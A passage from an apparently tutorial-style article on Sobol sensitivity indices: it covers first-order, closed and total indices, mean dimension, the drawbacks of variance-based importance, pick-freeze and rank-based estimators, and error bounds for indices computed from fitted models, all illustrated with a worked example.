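The last part is the variance that remains after learning $x_i$, averaged over its possible values. *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008) therefore recommends the first-order index for deciding which uncertain input to measure first. It calls the choice a gamble, because the actual value may reduce the variance by less than the average suggests, or even increase it. In the worked example, learning that $x_3 = 0$ lowers the variance from 0.867 to 0.422, but learning that $x_3 = 1$ raises it to 3.089. Averaged over all values of $x_3$, the remaining variance is exactly 0.867, so $S_3 = 0$.

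The **closed index** of a group of inputs, written $C_u$ here, is the share of variance that the best prediction from those inputs accounts for. That prediction is the sum of all terms that use only inputs in $u$, so

$$C_u = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[f(x) \mid x_u])}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))} = \sum_{\varnothing \neq v \subseteq u} S_v.$$

For inputs 1 and 2, the closed index is $C_{12} = S_1 + S_2 + S_{12}$. This is the share of variance due to the two inputs without any others, including the share $S_{12}$ due only to their interaction.

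The **total index** $T_i$ adds up the indices of all terms that contain $x_i$. With three inputs, $T_1 = S_1 + S_{12} + S_{13} + S_{123}$. The remaining terms make up the best prediction from all the other inputs, written $x_{-i}$, so

$$T_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[f(x) \mid x_{-i}])}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))} = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid x_{-i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

The total index is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if someone knew every input except $x_i$. For $x_3$ in the worked example, fixing the other inputs leaves a variance of $4x_1^2/3$, which averages $4/9$, or 51.3% of the total variance.

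*Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) credits Homma and Saltelli with introducing the total index in 1996 to include the interactions that the first-order index leaves out. The total index of a group of inputs is 1 minus the closed index of all the inputs outside the group. For any input, $0 \leq S_i \leq T_i \leq 1$. When the inputs are independent, the Shapley effect divides each interaction equally among its inputs and lies between $S_i$ and $T_i$.

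| Input | First-order index $S_i$ | Total index $T_i$ | Share from interactions $T_i - S_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.385 | 0.897 | 0.513 |
| $x_2$ | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### When an index is zero

Both $x_3$ and $x_4$ have a first-order index of zero, although the model uses $x_3$ and does not use $x_4$. Selecting inputs by $S_i$ alone would discard both, and discarding $x_3$ would remove the source of half the variance. The total index distinguishes them because it is positive for $x_3$ and zero for $x_4$.

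Saltelli and colleagues give a larger example in which the output is a weighted sum of four quantities, as in a composite index that combines data from statistical offices using weights from experts. The weights are uncertain too, so the model has eight inputs. The four quantities all average zero, so fixing any one weight leaves the expected output at zero, and all four weights have a first-order index of zero. Their total indices are above zero (0.002, 0.036, 0.183 and 0.578) because a larger weight makes the output vary more as its quantity changes.

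If we treat the data and the weights as two groups, the closed index of the weights is 0, so knowing all four weights would not reduce the expected variance. The closed index of the data is 0.2. The remaining 0.8 comes from interactions between the data and the weights, so the total index of the weights is 0.8.

A total index of zero is much stronger evidence. If $T_i = 0$, then $\mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid x_{-i})$ averages to zero. Since a variance cannot be negative, it must be zero at almost every setting of the other inputs. Changing $x_i$ then leaves the output the same, except on a set of points with total probability zero. For example, if the example model returned a special value only when $x_4$ was exactly 0.5, $T_4$ would still be zero, because a uniform input has zero probability of equaling 0.5. *sensobol* (2021), which presents software for calculating these indices, describes the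 total index as a standard tool for screening out inputs with no influence.

### Interactions and mean dimension

The difference $T_i - S_i$ is the share of variance from all interactions that involve $x_i$. The share from all interactions in the model is $1 - \sum_i S_i$. The differences do not add up to this share, because their sum counts each interaction once for every input in it. In the example, the differences for $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both 0.513 because both measure the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$, and the share from all interactions is also 0.513.

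If an input's total index is much larger than its first-order index, the input interacts strongly with others, but finding out which ones requires the indices of pairs and larger sets. Sobol' gives an example in which two inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. If $S_{ij}$ is much larger than both $S_i$ and $S_j$, compounds containing both elements probably play an important role. With ten inputs there are 1,023 indices, so Saltelli and colleagues suggest calculating the ten first-order and ten total indices as a summary.

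**Mean dimension** condenses the picture into one number. It is the average order of the terms, with each term weighted by its share of the variance:

$$\nu(f) = \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} |u|\, S_u = \sum_{i=1}^{d} T_i.$$

The two sums are equal because a term of order $k$ appears in the total indices of $k$ inputs. In the worked example, $\nu(f) = (15 + 4 + 2 \times 20)/39 = 1.51$. Gao and Zhao treat the shares as probabilities, so the mean dimension is the expected size of a random set of inputs that equals $u$ with probability $S_u$.

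Mean dimension ranges from 1, for a model without interactions, to $d$, for a model that is a single interaction among all its inputs, such as a product of $d$ independent inputs that all average zero. It can be close to 1 for other products. One of Sobol's test functions multiplies eight factors that each average 1. Two vary between 0 and 2, and the other six between 0.75 and 1.25. The first two inputs each have a first-order index of 0.329, and their interaction index is 0.110. The other six each have a first-order index of only 0.021. A formula for products in Hoyt and Owen (2020), *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, gives a mean dimension of 1.24, even though the decomposition has terms of every order up to eight.

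Hoyt and Owen also measured the mean dimension of a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The network calculates a score for each of the ten digits, then uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The ten scores had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 1.92 under all 13 input distributions they tried. Since a term of order 100 or more adds at least 99 times its share of the variance to $\nu(f) - 1$, such terms can together account for at most $0.92/99$, or less than 1%, of the variance.

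The probabilities had higher mean dimensions than the scores. When Hoyt and Owen drew each pixel's value from real images, the mean dimensions of the probabilities ranged from about 2.8 to 36, depending on the digit and the images. They attribute the increase to softmax, which exponentiates the scores and so turns sums into products. One limitation is that the sampled images look little like real digits, because every pixel was drawn independently, as the classical decomposition requires.

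Mean dimension is also useful in numerical integration, where some methods work best on functions dominated by low-order terms. An older measure, effective dimension, is the smallest order such that terms up to that order explain nearly all of the variance, typically 99%. *Walk on spheres and Array-RQMC* (2026) notes that mean dimension is much easier to estimate than effective dimension. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) uses mean dimension to investigate what causes interactions in trained networks.

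### Variance as a measure of importance

Sobol indices equate an input's importance with its share of variance. One drawback is that this share does not indicate the direction or shape of the input's effect. If $x$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$, the functions $x$, $-x$ and $2|x|$ all have a variance of $1/3$. The first rises, the second falls and the third is V-shaped, but replacing the main effect of $x_1$ in the worked example with any of them would leave every index unchanged.

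Razavi and Gupta raised an objection of this kind in support of their own method, VARS, which examines how much outputs differ between points at various distances apart. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) replies that sensitivity analysis is about importance, which variance clearly defines. VARS produces several measures for different distances, and it is not obvious which should guide a decision. This is a good defence of variance for ranking inputs, but someone who wants to know what the model does with an input still needs the shape of that input's effect.

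The simple remedy is to plot the terms as well. A main effect can be drawn as a curve and an interaction between two inputs as a surface or a heat map, but terms of order three or more are harder to draw. Saltelli and colleagues also plot the raw outputs against each input. In their weighted-sum example, the points for one of the weights form a cone, because the average output stays at zero while the spread grows with the weight. The plot therefore shows an influence that the first-order index misses.

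Another difficulty is that the indices, like the terms, depend on the input distribution. If $x_3$ in the worked example is uniform on $[0,1]$ instead of $[-1,1]$, the main effect of $x_1$ doubles, so its variance rises to $4/3$, while the variance of the interaction falls to $1/9$. Although the formula is the same, $S_1$ rises from 0.385 to 0.870 and $T_3$ falls from 0.513 to 0.072.

Changing one input's distribution can also alter the index of an input whose own distribution stays the same. Saltelli and colleagues demonstrate this with a model of the early stage of an epidemic. The two inputs that matter are a contact coefficient and the chance that a contact passes on the infection. They then simulate contact restrictions in two steps.

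| Average contact coefficient | $S_i$ of contact | $S_i$ of infection chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

Contact becomes rarer but accounts for a larger share of the variance because its distribution becomes more uneven. Its standard deviation grows from 0.6 to 2.2 times its average. This dependence on the distribution is useful if the distribution describes real uncertainty, since an analyst may want to know what drives the outcome under each policy. But if the analyst chose the ranges arbitrarily, the ranking of the inputs is partly arbitrary too.

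Variance can also understate rare but large effects. An effect of size 10 that occurs once in 1,000 cases has a variance of $100 \times 0.001 \times 0.999$, or about 0.1. Suppose a second, independent input adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. Its variance is 1, so the rare effect accounts for only 9% of the total, even though it is responsible for every output above 1. If the output is the dose of a pollutant and only high doses are dangerous, the Sobol indices rank the less important input first.

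A still larger rare effect can account for most of the variance, because its contribution grows with the square of its size. An effect of size 100 with the same frequency would account for 91% of the variance, even though it would make no difference in 999 cases out of 1,000. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) reports this kind of distortion in one region of the model, where a few extreme outputs stretched the distribution. Sobol indices ranked wind speed far above relative humidity. Of three measures based on the whole output distribution, one put wind speed only moderately ahead and two put humidity first.

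Saltelli and colleagues accept that variance is only one way to summarise uncertainty, but recommend it whenever the application allows. They advise analysts to decide what "importance" means before choosing a measure. If only part of the output range matters, they suggest Monte Carlo filtering, in which the analyst runs the model many times, separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, and checks which inputs are distributed differently in the two groups. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) examines indices for a chosen quantile of the output, such as the level that only 5% of outputs exceed.

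Other measures compare whole distributions. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (Da Veiga, 2021) describes the general method, which takes the distance between the output's original distribution and its distribution with $x_i$ fixed, then averages this distance over the values of $x_i$. If the distance is the squared difference between the two means, the result is $\mathrm{Var}(E[f(x) \mid x_i])$, the numerator of the first-order index. A distance that also responds to spread and tails can detect effects that this index misses. In the worked example, fixing $x_3$ changes the spread of the output but not its mean, so such a measure would be positive for $x_3$ even though $S_3 = 0$. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) gives a case where the Sobol indices of all single inputs are equal whatever the shapes of their distributions, while the paper's own measure changes with those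 shapes.

Most of these whole-distribution measures have no counterpart to the variance identity, and so no natural total to divide by. Da Veiga points out that subtracting two single-input measures from the measure for the pair therefore does not necessarily isolate the interaction between the two inputs. He proves that two measures based on kernels, which are functions that score how similar two outputs are, do have such a counterpart. One choice of kernel gives the ordinary Sobol indices. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) treats whole-distribution measures as complementary to Sobol indices, not as replacements.

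Measures that compare the output's whole distribution before and after learning one input can also miss interactions completely. In Gao and Zhao's example, the output is the product of two random signs, and learning either sign leaves the output's distribution unchanged. Any such measure is therefore zero for each input, although each has a total Sobol index of 1.

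## Estimating Sobol indices from samples

The integrals for the indices in the worked example can be solved by hand, but for a neural network or a forest of decision trees, an analyst has to estimate the indices from the model's outputs at sampled points. The obvious method is a double loop. The analyst fixes $x_i$ at a random value, runs the model at many settings of the other inputs and averages the outputs, then repeats this for many values of $x_i$ and takes the variance of the averages. With 1,000 values of $x_i$ and 1,000 runs at each, this takes a million runs for every input.

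Pick-freeze needs only two runs at each value. In *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, Zhang and Chen (2026) treat it as a double loop with an inner loop of fixed size. They show that the typical error of the plain double loop shrinks with the cube root of the number of runs, even at the best balance between the two loops. The error of pick-freeze shrinks with the square root. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many runs with the double loop and four times as many with pick-freeze.

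### The pick-freeze tables

The method works for any model that the analyst can run at chosen inputs, as long as the inputs are independent.

1. Draw $N$ points from the input distribution and write them as the rows of a table $A$, with one column for each input.
2. Draw another $N$ points independently and write them as a table $B$.
3. For each input $i$, make a mixed table $A_B^{(i)}$ by copying $A$ and replacing its column $i$ with column $i$ of $B$.
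4. Run the model on every row of every table.

Row $j$ of the mixed table matches row $j$ of $A$ in every column except $i$, and matches row $j$ of $B$ only in column $i$. Comparing the mixed table with $A$ leads to the total index, and comparing it with $B$ leads to the first-order index.

Start with the first-order index. Two points that share $x_i$ and have independent values of everything else give two outputs, $Y$ and $Y'$. Once $x_i$ is known, the outputs are independent and have the same average, $E[f(x) \mid x_i]$, so their product averages to the square of that number. Averaging over $x_i$ as well gives

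$$E[YY'] = E\big[E[f(x) \mid x_i]^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(E[f(x) \mid x_i]) + f_\varnothing^2.$$

Subtracting $f_\varnothing^2$ leaves the numerator of $S_i$. The Sobol estimator does this with sample averages:

$$\hat S_i = \frac{1}{\hat V}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(B)_j\, f(A_B^{(i)})_j - \hat f_\varnothing^{\,2}\right).$$

Here $f(B)_j$ is the output for row $j$ of $B$, and $\hat V$ estimates the output's variance. *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices* (Owen, 2012) mentions a proof by Janon and others that computing $\hat f_\varnothing$ by averaging both sets of outputs in the formula is better than averaging only one.

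The Saltelli estimator removes $f_\varnothing^2$ in another way. Rows of $A$ and $B$ are independent, so the product $f(B)_j f(A)_j$ also averages to $f_\varnothing^2$, and subtracting it row by row gives

$$\hat S_i = \frac{1}{\hat V}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(B)_j\left[f(A_B^{(i)})_j - f(A)_j\right].$$

Jansen's estimator for the total index compares the mixed table with $A$:

$$\hat T_i = \frac{1}{\hat V}\cdot\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[f(A)_j - f(A_B^{(i)})_j\right]^2.$$

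When all the inputs except $x_i$ are fixed, the two outputs in a row are independent draws from one distribution, with variance $v = \mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid x_{-i})$. Their difference averages zero, so its average square equals its variance, which is $v + v = 2v$. Half the squared difference therefore averages $v$. Averaging over the other inputs gives $E[\mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid x_{-i})]$, which is the numerator of $T_i$.

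Estimating all the first-order and total indices takes $N(d+2)$ model calls, because there are $d + 2$ tables with $N$ rows each. With $N = 1{,}000$, that is 6,000 calls for the four inputs of the worked example and 48,000 for a model with 46 inputs.

### Three rows by hand

The table applies the method to input 3 of the worked example, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2^2 + 2x_1x_3$.

| Row of $A$ | Row of $B$ | $f(A)$ | $f(B)$ | $f(A_B^{(3)})$ |
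|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.2, 0.8, 0.1 | −0.6, 0.4, −0.5, 0.9 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| −0.8, 0.6, 0.2, −0.7 | 0.3, −0.9, −0.4, 0.5 | −0.76 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 0.4, 0.9, −0.6, 0.4 | −0.7, 0.1, 0.9, −0.2 | 0.73 | −1.95 | 1.93 |

In the first row, the mixed point is $(0.5, -0.2, -0.5, 0.1)$ and its output is $0.5 + 0.04 - 0.5 = 0.04$. Half the squared difference from $f(A)$ is $1.30^2/2 = 0.845$. The other two rows give 0.461 and 0.720, and the three average 0.675. Dividing by the true variance of 0.867 gives an estimate of 0.78 for $T_3$, whose true value is 0.513.

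For $S_3$, the Saltelli estimator multiplies $f(B)$ by the change from $f(A)$ to $f(A_B^{(3)})$. The three products are −0.208, 0.835 and −2.340, which average −0.571, so the estimate of $S_3$ is −0.66. The true value is zero. A share of variance cannot be negative, but the formula can still produce a negative estimate.

The model does not use input 4, so swapping its column never changes the output. Every difference is exactly zero, and so is Jansen's estimate of $T_4$ in any sample.

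### How precise the estimates are

Three rows are far too few. In the worked example, one row contributes $2x_1^2(x_3 - x_3')^2$ to Jansen's estimate of $T_3$, where $x_3'$ is the value from $B$. The mean of this contribution is $4/9$ and its standard deviation is 0.81. If the output's variance is known, the standard error of $\hat T_3$ with 1,000 rows is $0.81/(0.867\sqrt{1000})$, or about 0.030. About 95% of samples of that size give an estimate between 0.455 and 0.571.

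A similar calculation gives a standard error of 0.037 for the Saltelli estimate of $S_3$. The true value is zero, so about half of all samples give a negative estimate. For the unused input 4, the Saltelli estimate is exactly zero because it also multiplies by a difference that is zero. The Sobol estimate for this input is instead the sample covariance between the outputs for $A$ and $B$, which are unrelated, so it varies around zero with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.032. The same holds for an unused input in any model, so a small positive Sobol estimate is not evidence that the model uses the input.

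Adding a constant to a model's output doesn't change its Sobol indices, but it can make estimates of them much noisier. If the example model returned 100 more at every point, the standard error of the Saltelli estimate of $S_3$ would rise from 0.037 to about 3.5, because each difference would be multiplied by a number near 100. Subtracting the average output from all outputs beforehand brings the standard error down to 0.035. Jansen's estimator doesn't need this step, because the constant cancels in the differences it uses.

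Analysts usually estimate the standard error with the bootstrap, which needs no new model calls. They draw $N$ row numbers at random with replacement, keep all $d+2$ outputs of each chosen row together, and recompute the indices. After repeating this perhaps 1,000 times, they report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recomputed values for each index.

Formulas based on the central limit theorem are an alternative. According to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025), pick-freeze estimates have a joint normal limit if the fourth power of the output has a finite average. *Statistical inference for Sobol pick freeze Monte Carlo method* (2013) uses such a limit to test whether an index is zero and whether one index is larger than another.

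Neither approach can account for model behavior that the sample missed. Suppose the example model used $x_4$, but only when $x_1$ exceeds 0.9998, which happens with probability 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 rows would contain no such point about 90% of the time. Jansen's estimate of $T_4$ would then be zero, and so would both ends of the bootstrap interval.

### Spreading the points more evenly

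Random points leave gaps and clusters. Low-discrepancy sequences, the best known of which Sobol also invented, fill the input space more evenly. For smooth functions of a few inputs, the error can shrink almost in proportion to $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) describes setting up the tables by generating points with $2d$ coordinates and using the first $d$ for $A$ and the rest for $B$. It also cites an observation by Kucherenko and others that ordinary random points may be more accurate for models with important high-order terms.

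The rows of such a sequence are not independent, so the bootstrap described above does not apply. A common solution is to randomise the whole sequence several times, compute the estimate with each version, and measure how much the estimates differ.

Latin hypercube sampling, a simpler scheme, cuts the range of each input into $N$ equally probable slices and puts exactly one point in each. Zhang and Chen proved that it leaves the convergence rate of pick-freeze unchanged, though earlier work had shown that it can reduce the variance. It improves the double loop considerably when the target is a single input. But it makes the values in the outer loop depend on one another, which interferes with estimators that correct the double loop's bias. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, two of these estimators, with a fixed number of runs in the inner loop, stopped improving even as the total number of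 runs increased.

### Small indices and interactions

A standard error of 0.035 is acceptable for an index of 0.4 but too large for one of 0.01. Reducing it to 0.0025, a quarter of the smaller index, would take 196,000 rows instead of 1,000. Small total indices are easier to estimate because the squared differences in Jansen's estimator shrink with the index. In the worked example, input 2 has a true $T_2$ of 0.103, and the standard error of its estimate is 0.004 with 1,000 rows.

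Owen gives an extreme case for first-order indices. The function is a product of three factors, with an average of 27 but a variance of only 1.42, and the smallest of its first-order indices is 0.048. In an earlier experiment by Sobol' and Myshetskaya with 256,000 samples, the original estimator returned 2.24 times the true value. Owen's remedy uses a third independent table, $C$. The second factor in the Saltelli product is already a difference, and Owen replaces the first factor, $f(B)_j$, with a difference too:

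$$\left[f(B)_j - f(B_C^{(i)})_j\right]\left[f(A_B^{(i)})_j - f(A)_j\right].$$

If the input hardly matters, both differences are small, so their product varies little. After adjusting for the extra model calls, Owen found this estimator about 4,000 times as efficient as Saltelli's for the smallest index. Much of the gain comes from removing the large average, since versions that subtracted the true average from one or both factors were 518 and 74 times as efficient. On another product function, with an average of 1, the new estimator was about 5 times as efficient as Saltelli's for an index of 0.010 but slightly worse for an index of 0.165.

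Owen's estimator relies on the input having a small total effect, not only a small first-order index. In the worked example, $S_3$ is zero but $T_3$ is large, so neither difference in the estimator is small. Its standard error for $S_3$ is 0.036, which is no lower than the Saltelli estimator's on centred outputs, and the Saltelli estimator uses fewer model calls.

Zhang and Chen compared six estimators of first-order indices on two standard test functions and a model of rainfall and river flow, with budgets from 5,000 to a million runs. With independent random points, Owen's estimator was best for indices below 0.1, and a covariance estimator like Sobol's was best for indices above 0.4. Zhang and Chen recommend a new estimator, the split jackknife, when the analyst doesn't know the index's rough size. It uses a double loop with about ten runs at each value of $x_i$, corrects the bias by leaving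 out parts of the data in turn, and estimates the overall average from a separate sample.

The choice is simpler for total indices. Puy and colleagues tested eight estimators on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs, and varied the input distributions, sampling method and number of runs. Jansen's estimator was among the most accurate, both for ranking the inputs and for matching the true values. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, found that for total indices the design with two base tables outperforms designs with more. They improved the results further by concentrating the runs on the most important inputs.

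Interaction indices are harder to estimate than those of single inputs. For inputs 1 and 3, the analyst usually makes a mixed table with both columns from $B$, estimates the closed index $C_{13}$, and calculates $S_{13} = C_{13} - S_1 - S_3$. The result includes the errors of all three estimates. The index of a triple combines seven closed indices, and that of a set of $k$ inputs combines $2^k - 1$. High-order indices are also often small, so their estimates may be mostly noise. Each pair also needs its own mixed table, and 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs.

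An estimator in the style of Jansen's avoids the subtraction of separately estimated indices. Gao and Zhao describe it for sets of any size, and for inputs 1 and 3 it averages

$$\tfrac14\left[f(A_B^{(13)})_j - f(A_B^{(1)})_j - f(A_B^{(3)})_j + f(A)_j\right]^2,$$

where $A_B^{(13)}$ is the table with both columns from $B$. Divided by the output's variance, this estimates the combined share of every term that contains both inputs, from the pair itself up to the highest order. In the worked example, the bracket equals $2(x_1' - x_1)(x_3' - x_3)$ and the average is $4/9$, the variance of the only such term. For inputs 1 and 2, the bracket is zero in every row. The estimate is never negative, and a single clearly nonzero bracket proves that the two inputs interact. For a set of $k$ inputs, the bracket contains $2^k$ outputs.

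### Working from a fixed data set

Sometimes the analyst has only a table of inputs and outputs and cannot run the model again. The data then contain no pairs of points that share $x_i$ exactly, so the estimators use points with close values of $x_i$ instead. The inputs must still be independent for the methods below to estimate Sobol indices. If the outputs are recorded outcomes rather than the model's predictions, the results describe the process that generated the data, and random noise in the outcomes counts towards the total variance.

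Binning, the simplest approach, sorts the $n$ points by $x_i$, cuts them into bins of $m$ points each, averages the outputs in each bin, and divides the variance of these averages by the variance of the output. Noise in the bin averages inflates the estimate. Zhang and Chen give the bias as $(1 - S_i)/m$ for the double loop, where the same problem occurs. Averaging also removes any variation of the main effect within a bin, which lowers the estimate.

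If 1,000 points from the worked example are split into 100 bins of ten, noise alone gives $x_3$ an index of about 0.10, although its true index is zero. With ten bins of 100, this spurious index falls to about 0.01, and the variation lost within bins lowers the estimate for $x_1$ by only 0.004. With two bins, the loss for $x_1$ is 0.096, a quarter of its index. If the number of bins grows like the cube root of $n$, both errors shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a smooth main effect, so ordinary sampling noise dominates. Binning pairs of inputs is much less practical, because a ten-by-ten grid leaves only ten points in each bin, which brings back the larger bias.

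Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, do without bins. Their estimator, which adapts a rank correlation coefficient of Sourav Chatterjee's, sorts the points by $x_i$ and multiplies each output by the next one in the order:

$$\hat S_i = \frac{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j Y_{N(j)} - \bar Y^2}{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j^2 - \bar Y^2}.$$

Here $Y_{N(j)}$ is the output of the point with the next larger value of $x_i$ after point $j$. For the point with the largest $x_i$, it is the output of the point with the smallest. Points next to each other in this order have nearly the same $x_i$ and unrelated values of the other inputs, so they act as an approximate pick-freeze pair. Sorting the same data by each input in turn gives all the first-order indices.

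Gamboa and colleagues compared this estimator with pick-freeze on a test function with six inputs, allowing each method 700 model calls. The mean squared error for the first input was 0.0010 with ranks and 0.0096 with pick-freeze. For the other five, the rank estimator's error was about a sixth of the pick-freeze error. Most of this advantage comes from the larger sample behind each estimate. The rank estimator uses all 700 points for every index, while pick-freeze divides them among seven tables of 100 rows. A sample seven times as large would by itself cut the mean squared error to about a seventh.

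The same effect appears in the worked example. With 6,000 calls, the standard error for $S_3$ is 0.018 with the rank estimator and 0.035 with pick-freeze. Even someone who can run the model freely may therefore prefer the rank estimator for first-order indices, but unlike pick-freeze, it does not estimate total indices.

A group of inputs has no natural order to sort by, so Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening*, pair each point with its nearest neighbours, measured by distance in the group's inputs. The average product of neighbouring outputs, minus the square of the average output, estimates the numerator of the group's closed index. For two inputs, subtracting their first-order indices from their closed index gives the index of their interaction.

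| Method | Estimates | Conditions | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | First-order indices | A smooth main effect and a suitable number of bins | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Ranks | First-order indices | A numerical input without ties; a bounded model with two bounded derivatives in that input | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Nearest neighbours | Closed indices of $k$ inputs | No tied distances, few extreme values, and a conditional average without jumps | About $1/\sqrt n$ for $k \leq 2$, about $1/n^{1/k}$ for $k \geq 3$ |

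The convergence rate for the rank-based estimator does not cover decision trees, because their outputs jump. However, Gamboa and colleagues' proof that the estimator converges for bounded outputs does not require smoothness.

The rate for nearest neighbours explains why total indices are so hard to estimate from fixed data. The total index of one input is 1 minus the closed index of all the others, so estimating it requires neighbours that are close in $d - 1$ inputs at once. With four inputs, halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as much data. With 46 inputs, it takes $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion, times as much. The exception is a group whose closed index is exactly zero, for which Chatterjee and colleagues prove an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ with any number of inputs. They use this result to test whether a group has any effect on the average output.

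*On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* describes a kernel-based estimator that does better in theory. It uses weighted averages of nearby points and can reach the $1/\sqrt n$ rate for all Sobol indices from one sample, but the computation it requires appears to grow exponentially with the order of the index.

### Sampling error and model error

Another option for a fixed data set is to fit a model to it and apply pick-freeze to the model. The result then has two errors. Sampling error is the difference between the estimated indices and the fitted model's exact ones. More runs of the model reduce it, and it is zero for some models, such as certain polynomials, because their indices can be calculated directly from their coefficients. Model error is the difference between the fitted model's exact indices and those of the true function. More runs do not reduce it, and a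 bootstrap over the rows of the pick-freeze tables does not detect it.

For someone who wants to explain the fitted model itself, only the sampling error matters. Someone who wants to learn about the true function needs to know how far a poor fit can distort the indices. Panin, in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, proves a simple bound. Let $g$ be the true function, and let $r$ be the typical error of the fitted model relative to the standard deviation of $g$:

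$$r = \sqrt{\frac{E[(g(x)-f(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(g(x))}}.$$

Then every Sobol index and every total index of $f$ is within $r$ of the corresponding index of $g$. If the true index is 0 or 1, the difference is at most $r^2$. For example, if $r = 0.1$, no index is wrong by more than 0.1, and an input that the true function does not use gets a total index of at most 0.01. The bound applies to any kind of fitted model.

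Panin derives both statements from a sharper inequality. If an index is $S$ for the true function and $\hat S$ for the fitted model, then

$$|S - \hat S| \leq \left(\sqrt{S(1-\hat S)} + \sqrt{\hat S(1-S)}\right) r.$$

When both functions are sums of the same two orthogonal terms with different coefficients, each can be drawn as an arrow in the plane with its two coefficients as coordinates. The first index is then the squared cosine of the arrow's angle to the first axis. If the angles are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the indices differ by $\sin(\alpha+\beta)\,|\sin(\alpha-\beta)|$. The first factor equals the expression in brackets. The second is at most $r$, because the distance between the arrows' tips is at least the perpendicular distance from one tip to the line through the other arrow.

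The worked example shows how large the model error can be. Suppose the true function is $x_1 + x_2^2 + 2x_1x_3$, but the analyst fits a model without interactions and gets the best possible one, $x_1 + x_2^2$. The missing interaction accounts for 51.3% of the variance, so $r = \sqrt{0.513} = 0.716$.

| Index | True function | Fitted model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | 0.385 | 0.789 | 0.405 |
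| $S_2$ | 0.103 | 0.211 | 0.108 |
| $T_1$ | 0.897 | 0.789 | 0.108 |
| $T_3$ | 0.513 | 0 | 0.513 |

All the differences are below 0.716. For $T_3$, the sharper inequality gives $\sqrt{0.513} \times 0.716 = 0.513$, which equals the difference, so no stronger guarantee is possible from this information. Jansen's estimator would return zero for the fitted model's $T_3$ in every sample, with no sampling error, even though half of the true function's variance comes from an interaction with $x_3$.

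As the fit improves, $r$ approaches zero and the indices converge to the true ones. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) tested three kinds of fitted model on two standard test functions, over 100 repetitions, and found that the average error of the first-order indices fell for all three as the training sample grew. But matching indices do not show that the fit is good, because functions with very different shapes can have the same indices, as $x$, $-x$ and $2|x|$ did earlier.

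Using the bound requires an estimate of $r$. If the outcomes contain no noise, as in a computer simulation, the prediction error on held-out test data gives an estimate directly. If the outcomes are noisy, the test error combines the noise with the model's own error. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared test error to the variance of the outcomes. As long as the model approximates $g$ at least as well as a constant would, $r$ is at most $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. An $R^2$ of 0.99 therefore guarantees that $r$ is at most 0.1, but an $R^2$ of 0.5 guarantees only that $r$ is at most 0.71, even if the model matches $g$ perfectly and all the test error is noise.

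The test data must also come from the input distribution that defines the indices. If they come from a different distribution, Panin multiplies the bound by a factor that compares the average errors of functions under the two distributions. The factor is infinite if the indices give weight to combinations of inputs that never occur in the data. For instance, if large flats always have balconies, we can't test how well the model predicts the rent of a large flat without one, yet pick-freeze runs the model on such flats when it swaps a column.

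## Models whose terms can be read off directly

Some fitted models need no pick-freeze tables because their formulas already separate the terms. The simplest are weighted sums of basis functions, each a product of functions of single inputs. Calculating any Sobol index from the weights takes only squaring, adding and dividing.

### Indices from squared coefficients

For each input, choose functions $\psi_0, \psi_1, \psi_2, \ldots$ that are orthonormal over that input's distribution, meaning that the product of any two different functions averages 0 and the square of each averages 1. Let $\psi_0$ be the constant 1. Each of the other functions then averages 0, because its product with $\psi_0$ is the function itself.

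A basis function for the whole model multiplies one such function from each input:

$$\phi_k(x) = \psi_{k_1}(x_1)\,\psi_{k_2}(x_2)\cdots\psi_{k_d}(x_d).$$

The label $k = (k_1, \ldots, k_d)$ lists which function is chosen for each input. Choosing $\psi_0$ for an input multiplies the product by 1, so $\phi_k$ depends on an input only if its entry in $k$ is nonzero. The model is $f(x) = \sum_k c_k\,\phi_k(x)$.

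If the inputs are independent, each basis function averages to zero over every input that it uses. Now add up all the weighted basis functions that use exactly the inputs in $u$. The result obeys the zero-average rule, and since only one set of terms does so, it must be $f_u$. Its variance is the sum of its squared coefficients, because the product of two different basis functions averages zero. Therefore

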